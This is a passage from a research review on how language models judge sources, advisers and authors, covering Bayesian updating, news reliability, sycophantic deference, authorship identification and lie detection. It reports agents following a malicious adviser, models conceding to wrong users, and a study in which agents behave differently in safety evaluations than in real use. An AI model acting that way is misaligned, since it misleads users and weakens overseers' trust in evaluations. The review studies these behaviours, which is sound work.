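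Those three models earned more when the prompt asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. Better inferences about the employer may not explain all of these gains, because only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance. DeepSeek's were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. The new prompt may have helped DeepSeek partly by changing its usual choice, since it had chosen to work less than 2 per cent of the time under the ordinary prompt.

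The opponents in rock-paper-scissors reasoned to three different depths. GPT-5 beat the human average against all of them and did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did worse. Sohail and colleagues fitted a model of belief updating to GPT-5's moves to estimate what it believed about its opponents. By this measure, GPT-5 identified the opponent's depth more accurately than people did at all three depths. However, these "beliefs" are properties of the fitted model, and a different model was the preferred explanation of GPT-5's choices.

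Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used a game in which the correct beliefs are known. A seeker and a hider each choose one of two actions. The seeker wins if the actions match, and the hider wins if they differ. Some opponents are algorithms that estimate what the other player will do, so researchers can read off these opponents' exact beliefs and the probabilities of their next actions.

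GPT-5.4 was much better at using a correct account of what its opponent believed than at inferring one. When it read records of earlier rounds and reported what it thought the opponent believed, its mean squared error was 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have got by always answering "50 per cent". In another test, 66.7 per cent of its decisions matched the best action when it relied on its own reports, compared with 96.3 per cent when the researchers gave it the opponent's true belief.

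These results are compatible with GPT-5's success at rock-paper-scissors. In the seeker's game, forecasts of 51 and 95 per cent lead to the same choice, so a player can do well with badly calibrated estimates. Xie, Zhao and Wilson also measured only GPT-5.4's reported estimates, and the model may have had better information that those estimates didn't reflect.

### Computing the posterior outside the model

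If language models contain a good deal of information about people but update poorly, a separate program can do the updating. In the hybrid system of Gelpí and colleagues, a language model proposes possible mental states and estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each. An inverse planning program then computes the posterior. For the blender review, the language model would have to suggest "promoter" and "buyer" and estimate how often each offers a discount code, and the program would calculate the probability of each from those estimates.

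Such a system follows Bayes' rule by construction, and its users can inspect the numbers used to reach each conclusion. Its answers still depend on the language model's suggestions and estimates.

Qiu and colleagues asked language models to rate a user's preferences from 1 to 5, and an external program used the ratings to choose a flight. This was generally more accurate than asking the models to recommend a flight directly.

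The method works for flights because a program can calculate which flight suits a given set of preferences. It is much harder to apply to an online shop with thousands of product descriptions. Exact calculation can also do worse if its assumptions are wrong. The fine-tuned language models outperformed the Bayesian Assistant with real people, whose choices did not always fit their stated preferences.

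What a hybrid system's success shows about the language model depends on which steps the model performed. In Gelpí and colleagues' system, the program applies Bayes' rule, so a good posterior is evidence that the language model supplied useful hypotheses and likelihoods, but not that it could have combined them itself. In Qiu and colleagues' version, the language model had already drawn conclusions about the user, and the improvement suggests that its ratings contained information that its recommendations did not use.

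In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) measured this loss inside two of the fine-tuned Gemma models. They used probes to read each model's beliefs about the user from its activations, then used an external program to calculate the best recommendation from those beliefs. The table shows the share of recommendations that matched the Bayesian Assistant's.

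| Gemma's training | Model alone | External calculation from its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 84% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 69% | 78% |

The model that learned from correct answers had more information about the user than it used. The model that learned from the Bayesian Assistant gained only two percentage points, so it was already using nearly everything the probes could find. Its remaining errors came mostly from imperfect beliefs or from the probes' imperfect reading of them.

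A small gain on its own would be ambiguous, because a model with no information about the user would gain nothing either. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore also edited the beliefs by replacing part of the model's activations with a pattern typical of a particular preference, such as one for cheap flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The model that learned from the Bayesian Assistant responded correctly 77 per cent of the time, on a measure that weights the two cases equally. The other model scored 52 per cent, which is close to chance. Edits at a single layer and token had no effect, so the belief seems to be spread across many layers and tokens.

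This is the best evidence in these studies that a language model can hold something like a posterior over what a person wants and act on it. But the model learned to do this through training designed for that purpose, and the original Gemma showed almost no sign of the ability.

### Why agreement with human ratings is not enough

GPT-4o had the highest correlations with both people and the rational model in Wu and colleagues' second experiment. But in ContainerWorld and MovieWorld, its explanations of behaviour did not fit its own predictions. The tasks differ, but these results suggest that a model can rate motives much as people do without having a single coherent account of how motives produce actions.

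Cruder methods can produce similar ratings. The earlier table of blender recommendations covered three levels of benevolence, each with and without a commission. If a model instead scored each speaker as their benevolence minus 0.2 for a commission, its scores across the six cases would have a correlation of 0.97 with the correct posterior. Yet this rule uses no likelihoods, and it subtracts the same amount for every speaker, although the commission should matter far more for the half-selfish speaker than for the others.

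To rule out a subtraction rule in people, Oktar and colleagues had to link the speaker's reward to the listener's, so that a larger bonus became a reason to trust the advice. Wu and colleagues did not give language models this version of the task. They also collected all 16 quality ratings for a scenario in one conversation, so a model could order its ratings sensibly by comparing each speaker with the previous ones, without working out what each recommendation implied on its own.

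Ratings like these also cannot show whether a model is calibrated. The credit card, the house and the drug are invented, so they have no true quality to compare with a rating of 70.

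## How models weigh advertisements, news outlets and advice

The prompts in the credit card, house and medicine scenarios stated who was speaking and what they stood to gain, and little else. Wu and colleagues used real advertisements in their third experiment, where a reader has to work out both the speaker's character and incentive.

### Sponsored videos

Wu and colleagues drew 300 sponsor messages at random from YouTube videos. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B the transcript of each message, the video's title, and the channel's name and description. The researchers had first used GPT-4o to rewrite the transcripts without brand names, so that the models could not rely on information about the products from their training.

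In separate conversations, each language model rated three things from 0 to 100: the product against its alternatives, the value of the deal to the YouTuber, and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers rather than about themselves. As before, Wu and colleagues fitted Oktar and colleagues' rational model to each language model's last two ratings and compared the rational model's predictions with the product ratings.

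In the written scenarios, these three models' average correlations with the rational model were between 0.85 and 0.91. With real advertisements, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19 across the models and four prompt styles.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the other details in a transcript distract models from the motive. When they added a sentence asking the model to consider the YouTuber's intentions and incentives, the correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, significantly in eight, but the highest correlation was still 0.31.

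They also compared the shortest quarter of the transcripts with the longest. In one condition, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for short transcripts and almost zero for long ones, and Llama also did better on short ones throughout. But six of the 24 correlations in this comparison are zero to at least 14 decimal places, which real ratings would hardly ever produce. In those cases the fitted model probably predicted the same rating for every advertisement, so the zeros can't show whether length matters.

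A low correlation on the advertisements is also weaker evidence of gullibility than one in the credit card scenario would be. Only the speaker and the bonus varied in that scenario, so a model had no other reason to change its rating. The 300 advertisements were for different products, and a model could reasonably prefer a website builder to a mobile game whatever it thought of the YouTuber. Wu and colleagues collected no human ratings for this task, so people might also depart from the rational model.

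The effect of the extra sentence is more informative, because it suggests that the models could take motives into account but did not do so fully by default. But the requests for the other two ratings also included the sentence, so it may simply have made all three ratings more alike.

### Judging a source and using the judgment

A model can give a source the wrong weight because it misjudges the source, or because it judges it correctly but doesn't use that judgment. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures in 13 models.

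Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. After a model answered, they told it the figure a news site had given and asked again. That figure was either correct or a third, half, two times or three times the correct value. Each of the 132 news sites had a reliability score that combined several published ratings. They define source discernment as the rank correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change in the model's answer.

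Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. When two sites made claims with the same error about the same question, models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51 or 52 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 per cent. A site's popularity had a slightly larger effect than its reliability. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards claims that would improve their answers, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

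One version of the prompt asked the model to rate the site's reliability before answering again. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so the models had some idea which sites were reliable. With this prompt, source discernment was 0.089 measured against the published scores, but 0.46 against the models' own ratings. So the models' answers depended much more on their opinions of the sites than on the sites' actual reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that both failures occur, because the models' ratings are imperfect and their answers only partly follow those ratings (0.46 is far below 1).

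Even an ideal reasoner would not score 1, because the size of a change should also depend on how sure the reasoner was of its initial answer and how far the claim was from that answer. The 0.46 may also overstate how much the models used their opinions of the sites. A model saw the claim when it rated the site, so an implausible figure could have lowered both the rating and the change. If the ratings were a stable opinion of each site, and reliability affected the answer only through that opinion, source discernment should have been roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19. It was less than half that, perhaps because models rated the same site differently from one claim to the next.

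In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap between what models said about sources and how they used them. The researchers generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. They instructed the models to disregard untrustworthy documents. The table gives percentage error rates for the fan fiction.

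| Model | Repeats a fact found only in the story | Wrong when the story contradicts Britannica | Uses the story in a factual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

When asked separately, every model could identify the better sources. One summary by Gemini 2.5 Pro began with a note that fan fiction is not a factual source, but ended with a grant programme that appeared only in the story.

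The results in the first column look the worst but are the least informative about inference. A story may well borrow true details about an agency, and the story's figure was the only one available, so it could still have been the best guess. The models' mistake was to state the figure despite instructions to say "I don't know". In the second column, where the models had to choose between two sources, the reasoning models nearly always preferred the encyclopaedia.

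Both studies measure reliability in general. A news site may be unreliable because its writers are careless or because they are partisan, and fan fiction is unreliable as a source of facts even though its author is usually neither mistaken nor dishonest. A model could score perfectly on both tests by ranking websites by reliability, without representing why people write for them.

### Hints from a source of stated accuracy

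The right amount of trust in a news site is hard to calculate. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, avoided this problem by stating the source's accuracy in the prompt. They gave models four-option multiple-choice questions and a hint from a "predictor" that is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random.

Suppose the predictor names option X. If X is right, the probability of this hint is r. If another option is right, the probability is (1 − r)/3. The hint therefore multiplies the odds on X by the ratio of these two, and the log odds change by

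Δ = log [3r / (1 − r)]

At r = 25 per cent, which is chance, the ratio is 1 and the hint should have no effect. At 95 per cent the hint should multiply the odds on X by 57. At 5 per cent it should divide them by about 6, because the predictor picked X and is nearly always wrong. At 0 per cent it should rule X out.

Guo and colleagues tested two small models and estimated each model's probabilities from hundreds of answers to the same question. The table shows the average change in the log odds of the named option.

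| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |
| 100% | +∞ | 2.10 | 4.41 |

Without a hint, each model chose the named option about 49 per cent of the time. When the prompt said that the predictor was never right, Gemma chose it 73 per cent of the time and Qwen 79 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the named option should rise by 5.89 as the predictor's stated accuracy goes from 5 to 95 per cent. They rose by 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Qwen's response is far too flat, and it is almost exactly right at 95 per cent only because it happens to cross the correct curve there.

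Both models moved further towards a professor's suggestion than towards a dog's, but the dog's still raised the log odds of the suggested answer by more than 2. Describing the source as "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" greatly weakened the effect but did not reverse it. The suggestion still raised the log odds by about 0.44 in both models, even though someone who wants to mislead would avoid naming the right answer.

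These models have only a few billion parameters, and small models also did much worse than large ones in Wu and colleagues' scenarios. Larger models can make better use of evidence about accuracy. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a log of two villagers' forecasts about a river. One villager had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models gave a new forecast more credence when it came from the better forecaster, with differences ranging from 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100. Taken at face value, the records imply probabilities of 90 and 50 per cent, a difference of 40 points, so most of the models adjusted in the right direction but by too little.

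Five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster more about hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever. They gave the same villager almost no extra trust when he or she blamed spirits. The models therefore did not assume that someone accurate on one subject was equally accurate on others. But Guan supplied the villagers' forecasting records in the prompt, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues' models relied on what they had learned about news sites in training. The villagers also had no reason to mislead anyone, so the experiment tests judgments of competence rather than motive.

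### Advisers who want an agent to fail

*Under the Influence* tested how six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, respond to advice from a source with a hidden motive. The models acted as agents in three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that carried viruses, picking the best offer in an online market that included a scam, and choosing the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 had the solution and sent the agents suggestions, with instructions to help in some runs and to mislead in others. The agents were told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

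On average, the agents succeeded about 71 per cent of the time without advice, 91 per cent with helpful advice and 31 per cent with malicious advice. The experiment used only 24 tasks, but malicious advice hurt the agents' performance in every kind of task.

The researchers then asked the agents to rate the suggested action before taking it, from −1 for an action that would defeat the purpose of the task to 1 for the best possible action. Malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The researchers concluded that the agents could evaluate the advice but trusted the adviser naively.

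These ratings are of the recommended action rather than the adviser. An agent can recognise that a link probably leads to a virus without considering why someone would recommend it. The result shows that the agents could have rejected much of the bad advice on its merits, but it doesn't show that they had detected any malice.

The study also tested a program that infers the adviser's intentions outside the model. In separate conversations, the model identifies the suggested action, rates that action without seeing the advice, and chooses an action of its own. If λ is the current probability that the adviser is helpful and v is the rating, Bayes' rule gives

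P(helpful | v) = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

A rating of −0.47 lowers the probability from a prior of 0.5 to about 0.27. The program moves λ part of the way towards this value and follows the advice only if λ exceeds the agent's usual success rate.

With the program, the agents succeeded about 67 per cent of the time with malicious advice and 74 per cent with helpful advice. Both figures are close to the 71 per cent they achieved alone, so the program mostly worked by removing the adviser's influence. This is because the program sets λ to 0.5 at the start and the agents' success rate is around 0.7, so an adviser needs a very high rating before the agent uses its advice. A warning alone that the advice might be manipulative gave success rates of about 49 per cent with malicious advice and 76 per cent with helpful advice.

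### Deference to the user

Some of these results might come from post-training rather than a failure to infer motives. Human judges often prefer agreeable replies, so a chatbot may learn to go along with a suggestion even when it has enough information to infer that the source is unreliable.

Guo and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. When the professor said that the answer was *not* X, both models moved away from X. They apparently followed the hint in whichever direction it was stated, and failed only when they had to infer that a bad predictor's choice counts against an option. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated the malicious actor's suggestion as an instruction. Guo and colleagues also trained a small network on artificial questions and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to move towards the uninformative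 source too. This shows that such rewards can produce the pattern, but not that they produced it in Gemma or Qwen.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured deference separately from the ability to tell good challenges from bad ones. They selected questions that each of seven models consistently answered correctly or consistently answered wrongly. A simulated user then disagreed, arguing for a wrong answer in the first case and the right one in the second. If H is the share of right users to whom the model concedes, and F the share of wrong users, then

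sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that concedes to 80 per cent of right users and 20 per cent of wrong ones has a sensitivity of 1.68 and no bias. In an invented example, a model that concedes to 97 per cent of right users and 80 per cent of wrong ones accepts more corrections, but its sensitivity is only 1.04, and its bias of −1.36 means it concedes very readily.

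The models differed greatly on both measures. GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro had sensitivities between 1.5 and 1.8 and conceded to wrong users at most a quarter of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models had sensitivities below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B conceded in at least 96 per cent of conversations whether the user was right or wrong, though it abandoned only 4 per cent of its correct answers when the user asked it to double-check.

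When users cited a textbook, five of the seven models became more willing to concede, and four became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the fakes should have done better with citations. Telling the models to revise their answers only on good evidence mostly changed how readily they conceded. When users claimed authority, this instruction reduced Llama's rate of conceding to wrong users from 97 to 11 per cent, but it also reduced the rate for right users from 99 to 38 per cent.

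A model could show sensitivity in this experiment without judging the user. If it ignored the user's claims and solved the question again, it would also concede more often to users who were right. The experiment is therefore better evidence that deference varies between models than that any of them can recognise manipulation.

Llama's concessions also poorly predict its actions. In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Under similar kinds of pressure, Llama and four other models did not change the address in any of their 960 conversations with unverified users.

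Deference to the user cannot explain all of these results. Ashkinaze and colleagues retested two models, presenting the claim as a search result instead of a user's report, and source discernment remained low. In the SMeL Test, the user had asked the model to ignore bad sources, so a deferential model should have ignored them. The adviser in *Under the Influence* was not the user, and following its malicious advice defeated the agent's assigned task. A broader habit of relying on whatever is in the prompt could explain these cases. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would show whether the habit comes from post-training, but none of these studies made that comparison.

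## Identifying authors and detecting lies from text alone

The news sites, villagers and professors in those experiments came with a name, a record or a role. An unsigned review has none of these, so a reader has only the words to go on. Recent models can often name the writer if they know that person's other work. Models have done much worse at detecting lies, though the published tests mostly use older or weaker models.

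### Naming the writer

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The largest dataset was 15,136 anonymous reviews, by 3,342 people, of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.03 per cent of the time, even with a list of the 3,342 reviewers.

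The researchers also collected public texts newer than Fable's training data. Fable found the username behind 31 per cent of 1,258 Reddit comments and named at least one author of 46 per cent of recent papers on language processing.

Models recognise AI writers too. Given texts by 34 AI models, Fable named the right developer for 99.8 per cent of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but only 35 per cent of texts from eight other developers. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

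A model's success at identifying a writer depends heavily on how familiar it already is with that person. To measure familiarity, Desai and colleagues gave models only a person's name and asked for a rating from 0 to 3. Fable correctly named the reviewer for 76 per cent of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. The table shows its accuracy on a sample of Reddit comments at its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

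| Fable's familiarity with the account | Low effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 89% |

More reasoning helped most with accounts that were slightly familiar to Fable, apparently because it could recover weak memories of how those people write. It had little to recover for unfamiliar accounts.

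A model might also name an author by knowing who works on a topic. The researchers tested this with Opus 5.5 on 34 papers. The model named one of the authors for 12 per cent of the papers when given five keywords, 53 per cent when given the title and abstract, and 76 per cent when given the full text. The full text therefore helps, but it contains methods and citations as well as style. The comparison isn't exact, because the topic-only prompts asked for two researchers in the field and told the model that nobody was asking who wrote the paper.

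In another test, Gemini 4 Argon rewrote the texts to disguise their style while keeping the content. Opus's accuracy fell only from 35 to 31 per cent on papers, but from about 41 to 15 per cent on a second set of private reviews. Wording seems to matter much more for reviews, perhaps because a paper's subject already narrows down the possible authors.

Fable's confidence was informative but poorly calibrated. On the public texts, its average confidence was 17 per cent, but it was right 27 per cent of the time. When its confidence was at least 25 per cent, it was right 87 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most confident model on average but did very badly.

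One experiment comes closer to testing prediction than these question-answering results do. Opus wrote two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 accounts, given only the username and the forum, and then tried to identify which account each comment imitated. It succeeded at least once for 45 per cent of the accounts that it both rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, and never for accounts that met neither condition. A model's knowledge of a writer can evidently shape the text it produces as well as its answers. However, Opus judged its own imitations, so they may have reproduced only the features that Opus associates with each account.

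None of this requires the model to infer the writer's goals. A model that identified a reviewer could use that person's past conduct as a prior on their honesty, but Desai and colleagues did not test whether models do this.

### How researchers know that a statement is a lie

A researcher can check a byline. Checking whether someone believed what they wrote is much harder, and the method affects the result.

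*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 289 reports on programs that detect lies from text. Only 12 per cent of the reports used statements that someone could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video. In another 38 per cent, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to comply. In 26 per cent, researchers inferred dishonesty from indirect evidence, such as a court's decision or other people's impressions.

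Across 3,653 classifiers and 97 datasets, the average accuracy was 74.4 per cent, after adjusting to a test in which half the statements are lies. Methods in which trained people score a statement for specific features reach about 70 per cent. Loconte and colleagues take these similar results as evidence of an accuracy ceiling between 70 and 75 per cent. But an average can't establish a ceiling, because some datasets are easier than others and errors in the labels can move scores in either direction.

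Some high scores may have little to do with lying. About a quarter of the reports used a collection of genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones written by paid crowd workers. A classifier could separate these by learning how crowd workers write. Accuracy also fell by 4.7 percentage points on average when researchers trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, defined dishonesty by the writer's belief. In two of their three datasets, one German and one English, people chose a statement that they strongly believed, then confirmed and explained their choice. Each person then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite. Someone who believed that camels store water in their humps was therefore honest when arguing for that false claim and dishonest when arguing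 for the true one, that the humps store fat.

None of the language features the researchers measured correlated significantly with dishonesty in any of the three datasets. They scored classifiers by macro-F1, which averages performance on honest and dishonest texts and is about 0.5 for random guessing. The best prompts for language models reached only 0.53 to 0.57, excluding one inflated score from a model that labeled every text dishonest. On an older dataset of opinions about topics such as abortion and euthanasia, a fine-tuned model reached almost 0.8.

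Velutharambath and colleagues attribute such successes to quirks of the datasets. One possible quirk is that most writers agree with each other. If 80 per cent of them support legal abortion (an invented figure), and half the essays on each side are assigned as lies regardless of the writer's opinion, this is what happens:

P(honest | essay supports) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

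A program could be right 80 per cent of the time by calling every supporting essay honest and every opposing one dishonest. It would be inferring soundly from what people tend to believe, without detecting any sign of lying. Velutharambath and colleagues made this shortcut less reliable by choosing statements on which people's beliefs varied.

Another reason their own datasets are a severe test is that participants who argued against their beliefs had little at stake, much like members of a debating club. A promoter who hopes to sell a blender might leave more traces of deception, or might hide them more carefully.

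### Lies inside mostly true accounts

Real liars often change only part of a story. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, asked 1,042 people to describe something that had happened to them, such as a car accident or a job interview. They also wrote a version with lies that would benefit them, for example by getting them a larger payout for the damage. They then marked their own lies, which made up about a third of the words on average. Many of the lies drew on the writer's other experiences.

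The best classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, was 64 per cent accurate. It correctly identified 73 per cent of the deceptive accounts and 55 per cent of the truthful ones. A model that had reached 79 per cent accuracy on three earlier datasets reached 56 per cent here. Llama did somewhat better on accounts that contained more lies, as one would expect if the true parts carry little evidence of dishonesty.

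### Theories of lying change the verdicts more than the accuracy

Better instructions might help a model that overlooks the right cues. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested this with seven psychological theories of deception. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 700 statements from five datasets: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews in which students denied cheating. Every prompt described a theory, and half also included passages from the theory's literature.

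Overall accuracy was 54.6 per cent, which Markowitz and Levine describe as in line with typical human performance. The extra passages made no difference. The theories mainly changed how readily the models called something a lie. Average accuracy varied only from 50.9 to 58.8 per cent between theories, but the share of statements that the models judged truthful varied from 32 to 88 per cent. The lowest share came from the verifiability approach, which predicts that honest people give details that others could check. The highest came from truth-default theory, which holds that most communication is honest and that people believe it by default.

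Results for a single dataset can hide this. On one set of cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30 to 73 per cent depending on the theory. That set may have contained more truths than lies, because the researchers used every available statement from the smaller datasets. If so, a model that called nearly everything true would score well and one that called nearly everything a lie would score badly, even if neither could tell truths from lies. A score of 30 per cent therefore does not necessarily mean that the models read useful cues backwards.

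### What weak evidence implies

Most tests contain about as many lies as truths, unlike most places where people read. Suppose a cue catches 64 per cent of lies and clears 64 per cent of truths, and 10 per cent of statements are lies. The probability that a flagged statement is a lie is

(0.10 × 0.64) / (0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.36) = 0.064 / 0.388

or about 16 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies and other proportions of lies, assuming that the reader is equally accurate on lies and truths.

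| Reader's accuracy | Half are lies | 10% are lies | 1% are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.6% | 55% | 12% | 1% |
| 64% | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| 74.4% | 74% | 24% | 3% |

If a tenth of statements are lies, a reader with any of these accuracies should still think a flagged statement is probably honest. A reader forced to choose between "lie" and "truth" would be right most often by always choosing "truth". Loconte and colleagues estimate that lie detectors average 83.6 per cent accuracy on datasets where 90 per cent of the statements are of one kind, which is worse than the 90 per cent they would get by always choosing the common kind.

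A model that usually says "truth" in a test with equal numbers of truths and lies may therefore be applying a reasonable prior from ordinary life, but that probably doesn't fully explain the bias. In an earlier study by Markowitz and Hancock, which Markowitz and Levine describe, chatbots still judged far too many statements truthful after the researchers told them the real proportion of lies. Some of the language models that Velutharambath and colleagues tested also favoured "truthful" with a simple prompt but "deceptive" when asked to reason step by step about the same texts.

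### Uninformative text or a poor reader

People detect lies barely better than chance because most signs of lying are weak and people rely on some of the wrong ones, according to *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026). Low accuracy in a language model may likewise mean that the text contains little evidence or that the model misses it.

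The evidence in the text sets a limit for every reader. If half the statements are lies, the best possible accuracy is

1 − ½ Σ min[p(text | honest), p(text | dishonest)]

where the sum runs over all possible texts and measures how much the two kinds of writing overlap. If liars wrote exactly as honest people do, the sum would be 1 and nobody could beat 50 per cent. A limit of 64 per cent would mean an overlap of 0.72. Even a perfect Bayesian would then be wrong about more than a third of the statements.

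Nobody knows these probabilities for human liars, but researchers do know them for sources they build themselves. In Jerpelea's experiment with a planted variable, even the ideal observer fell about 24 points short of perfect accuracy, so that much of the shortfall was due to the text. Another 18 or 19 points were due to the network or the probe.

For human writing, the best way to show that a model misses evidence in a text is to find another reader that uses it. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly judged whether a human or an AI wrote the prose 55 per cent of the time, while Fable did so 94 per cent of the time. The documents therefore contained evidence that GPT-4o missed. Similarly, Pfründer and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished remembered stories from imagined ones with 78 per cent accuracy, so those texts also contain useful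 evidence. But it may be evidence of imagination, which a novelist's writing would also contain, rather than of an intention to deceive.

Every reader tested so far has done poorly, which suggests that the text is uninformative but doesn't prove it. In Velutharambath and colleagues' datasets, classifiers using selected linguistic features, fine-tuned models and prompted language models all performed close to chance. Larger language models did little better than smaller ones, but the largest were GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The studies in Loconte and colleagues' review all date from March 2025 or earlier. These results are a poor guide to what newer models can do, just as GPT-4o's failure to recognise AI prose would have been a poor guide to what Fable could do.

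A stronger test would give current frontier models statements whose writers' beliefs are known, and check any improvement on new datasets collected in other ways. It should also ask for probabilities, because a verdict alone doesn't distinguish a model that is confidently wrong from one that recognises the text is uninformative and would answer close to 50 per cent in a balanced test. Markowitz and Levine, like Velutharambath and colleagues, asked for a verdict and an explanation but not a probability.

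Researchers could also add evidence of known strength, such as a receipt that honest buyers can produce four times as often as promoters. If a model updated correctly on the receipt but stayed near 50 per cent without it, that would suggest that the model can use evidence but the text alone provides little. The model's activations may also contain information that does not appear in its verdicts.

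### Inferring why someone wrote a prompt

A prompt also has an author, who may want help or may want to see how the model behaves. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often say they recognise an evaluation.

Such remarks alone don't show that a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Suppose it mentions the possibility of a test in 90 per cent of evaluations (the figures here are invented). If it did so just as often on ordinary prompts, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the remarks would be no evidence of a test. If it did so on 1 per cent of ordinary prompts, the ratio would be 90, but if only one prompt in a thousand were a test, about 8 per cent of the prompts that drew such a remark would be tests. A model could also mention the possibility while giving it a low probability.

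A model's belief about what the evaluator wants to learn may affect its behaviour more than its awareness of being tested. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models acting as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what it was testing changed their performance substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the objective had opposite effects. The gap between evaluation and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the objective.

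## Traits, beliefs and motives in models' internal states

A model's activations may contain useful information about a text's author even when the model judges the text inaccurately. Researchers can use probes to look for this information, but no correct posterior is available for a human writer, so they have to rule out other reasons why a probe might succeed.

### The skill of a chess player

Skill at chess is one of the easier traits to study, because the Elo system rates each player by their results. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers on 16 million games between people. The networks received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned only to predict the next character. They had no access to the rules or the players' ratings. The larger network, with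 50 million parameters, still made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time.

Strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating a player's skill should help a model predict moves. Karvonen trained linear probes to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The best probe on the larger network was right 90.5 per cent of the time. A probe on an untrained network with random weights was right 69.3 per cent of the time, so training accounts for the gain of 21.2 percentage points.

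This was also an easy version of the task, since most of the games were by players rated between 1550 and 1900. A probe trained to predict the rating itself could do so only roughly, with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for the random network.

To test whether the network used the estimate, Karvonen subtracted the average activations for weak players' games from those for strong players' games and added the resulting "skill vector" to the network's activations as it played. A second version of the vector came from the probe. The table gives the larger network's win rates, in per cent, over 5,000 games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting.

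| Starting position | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.9 | 69.6 | 72.3 |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9 | 16.7 | 43.2 |

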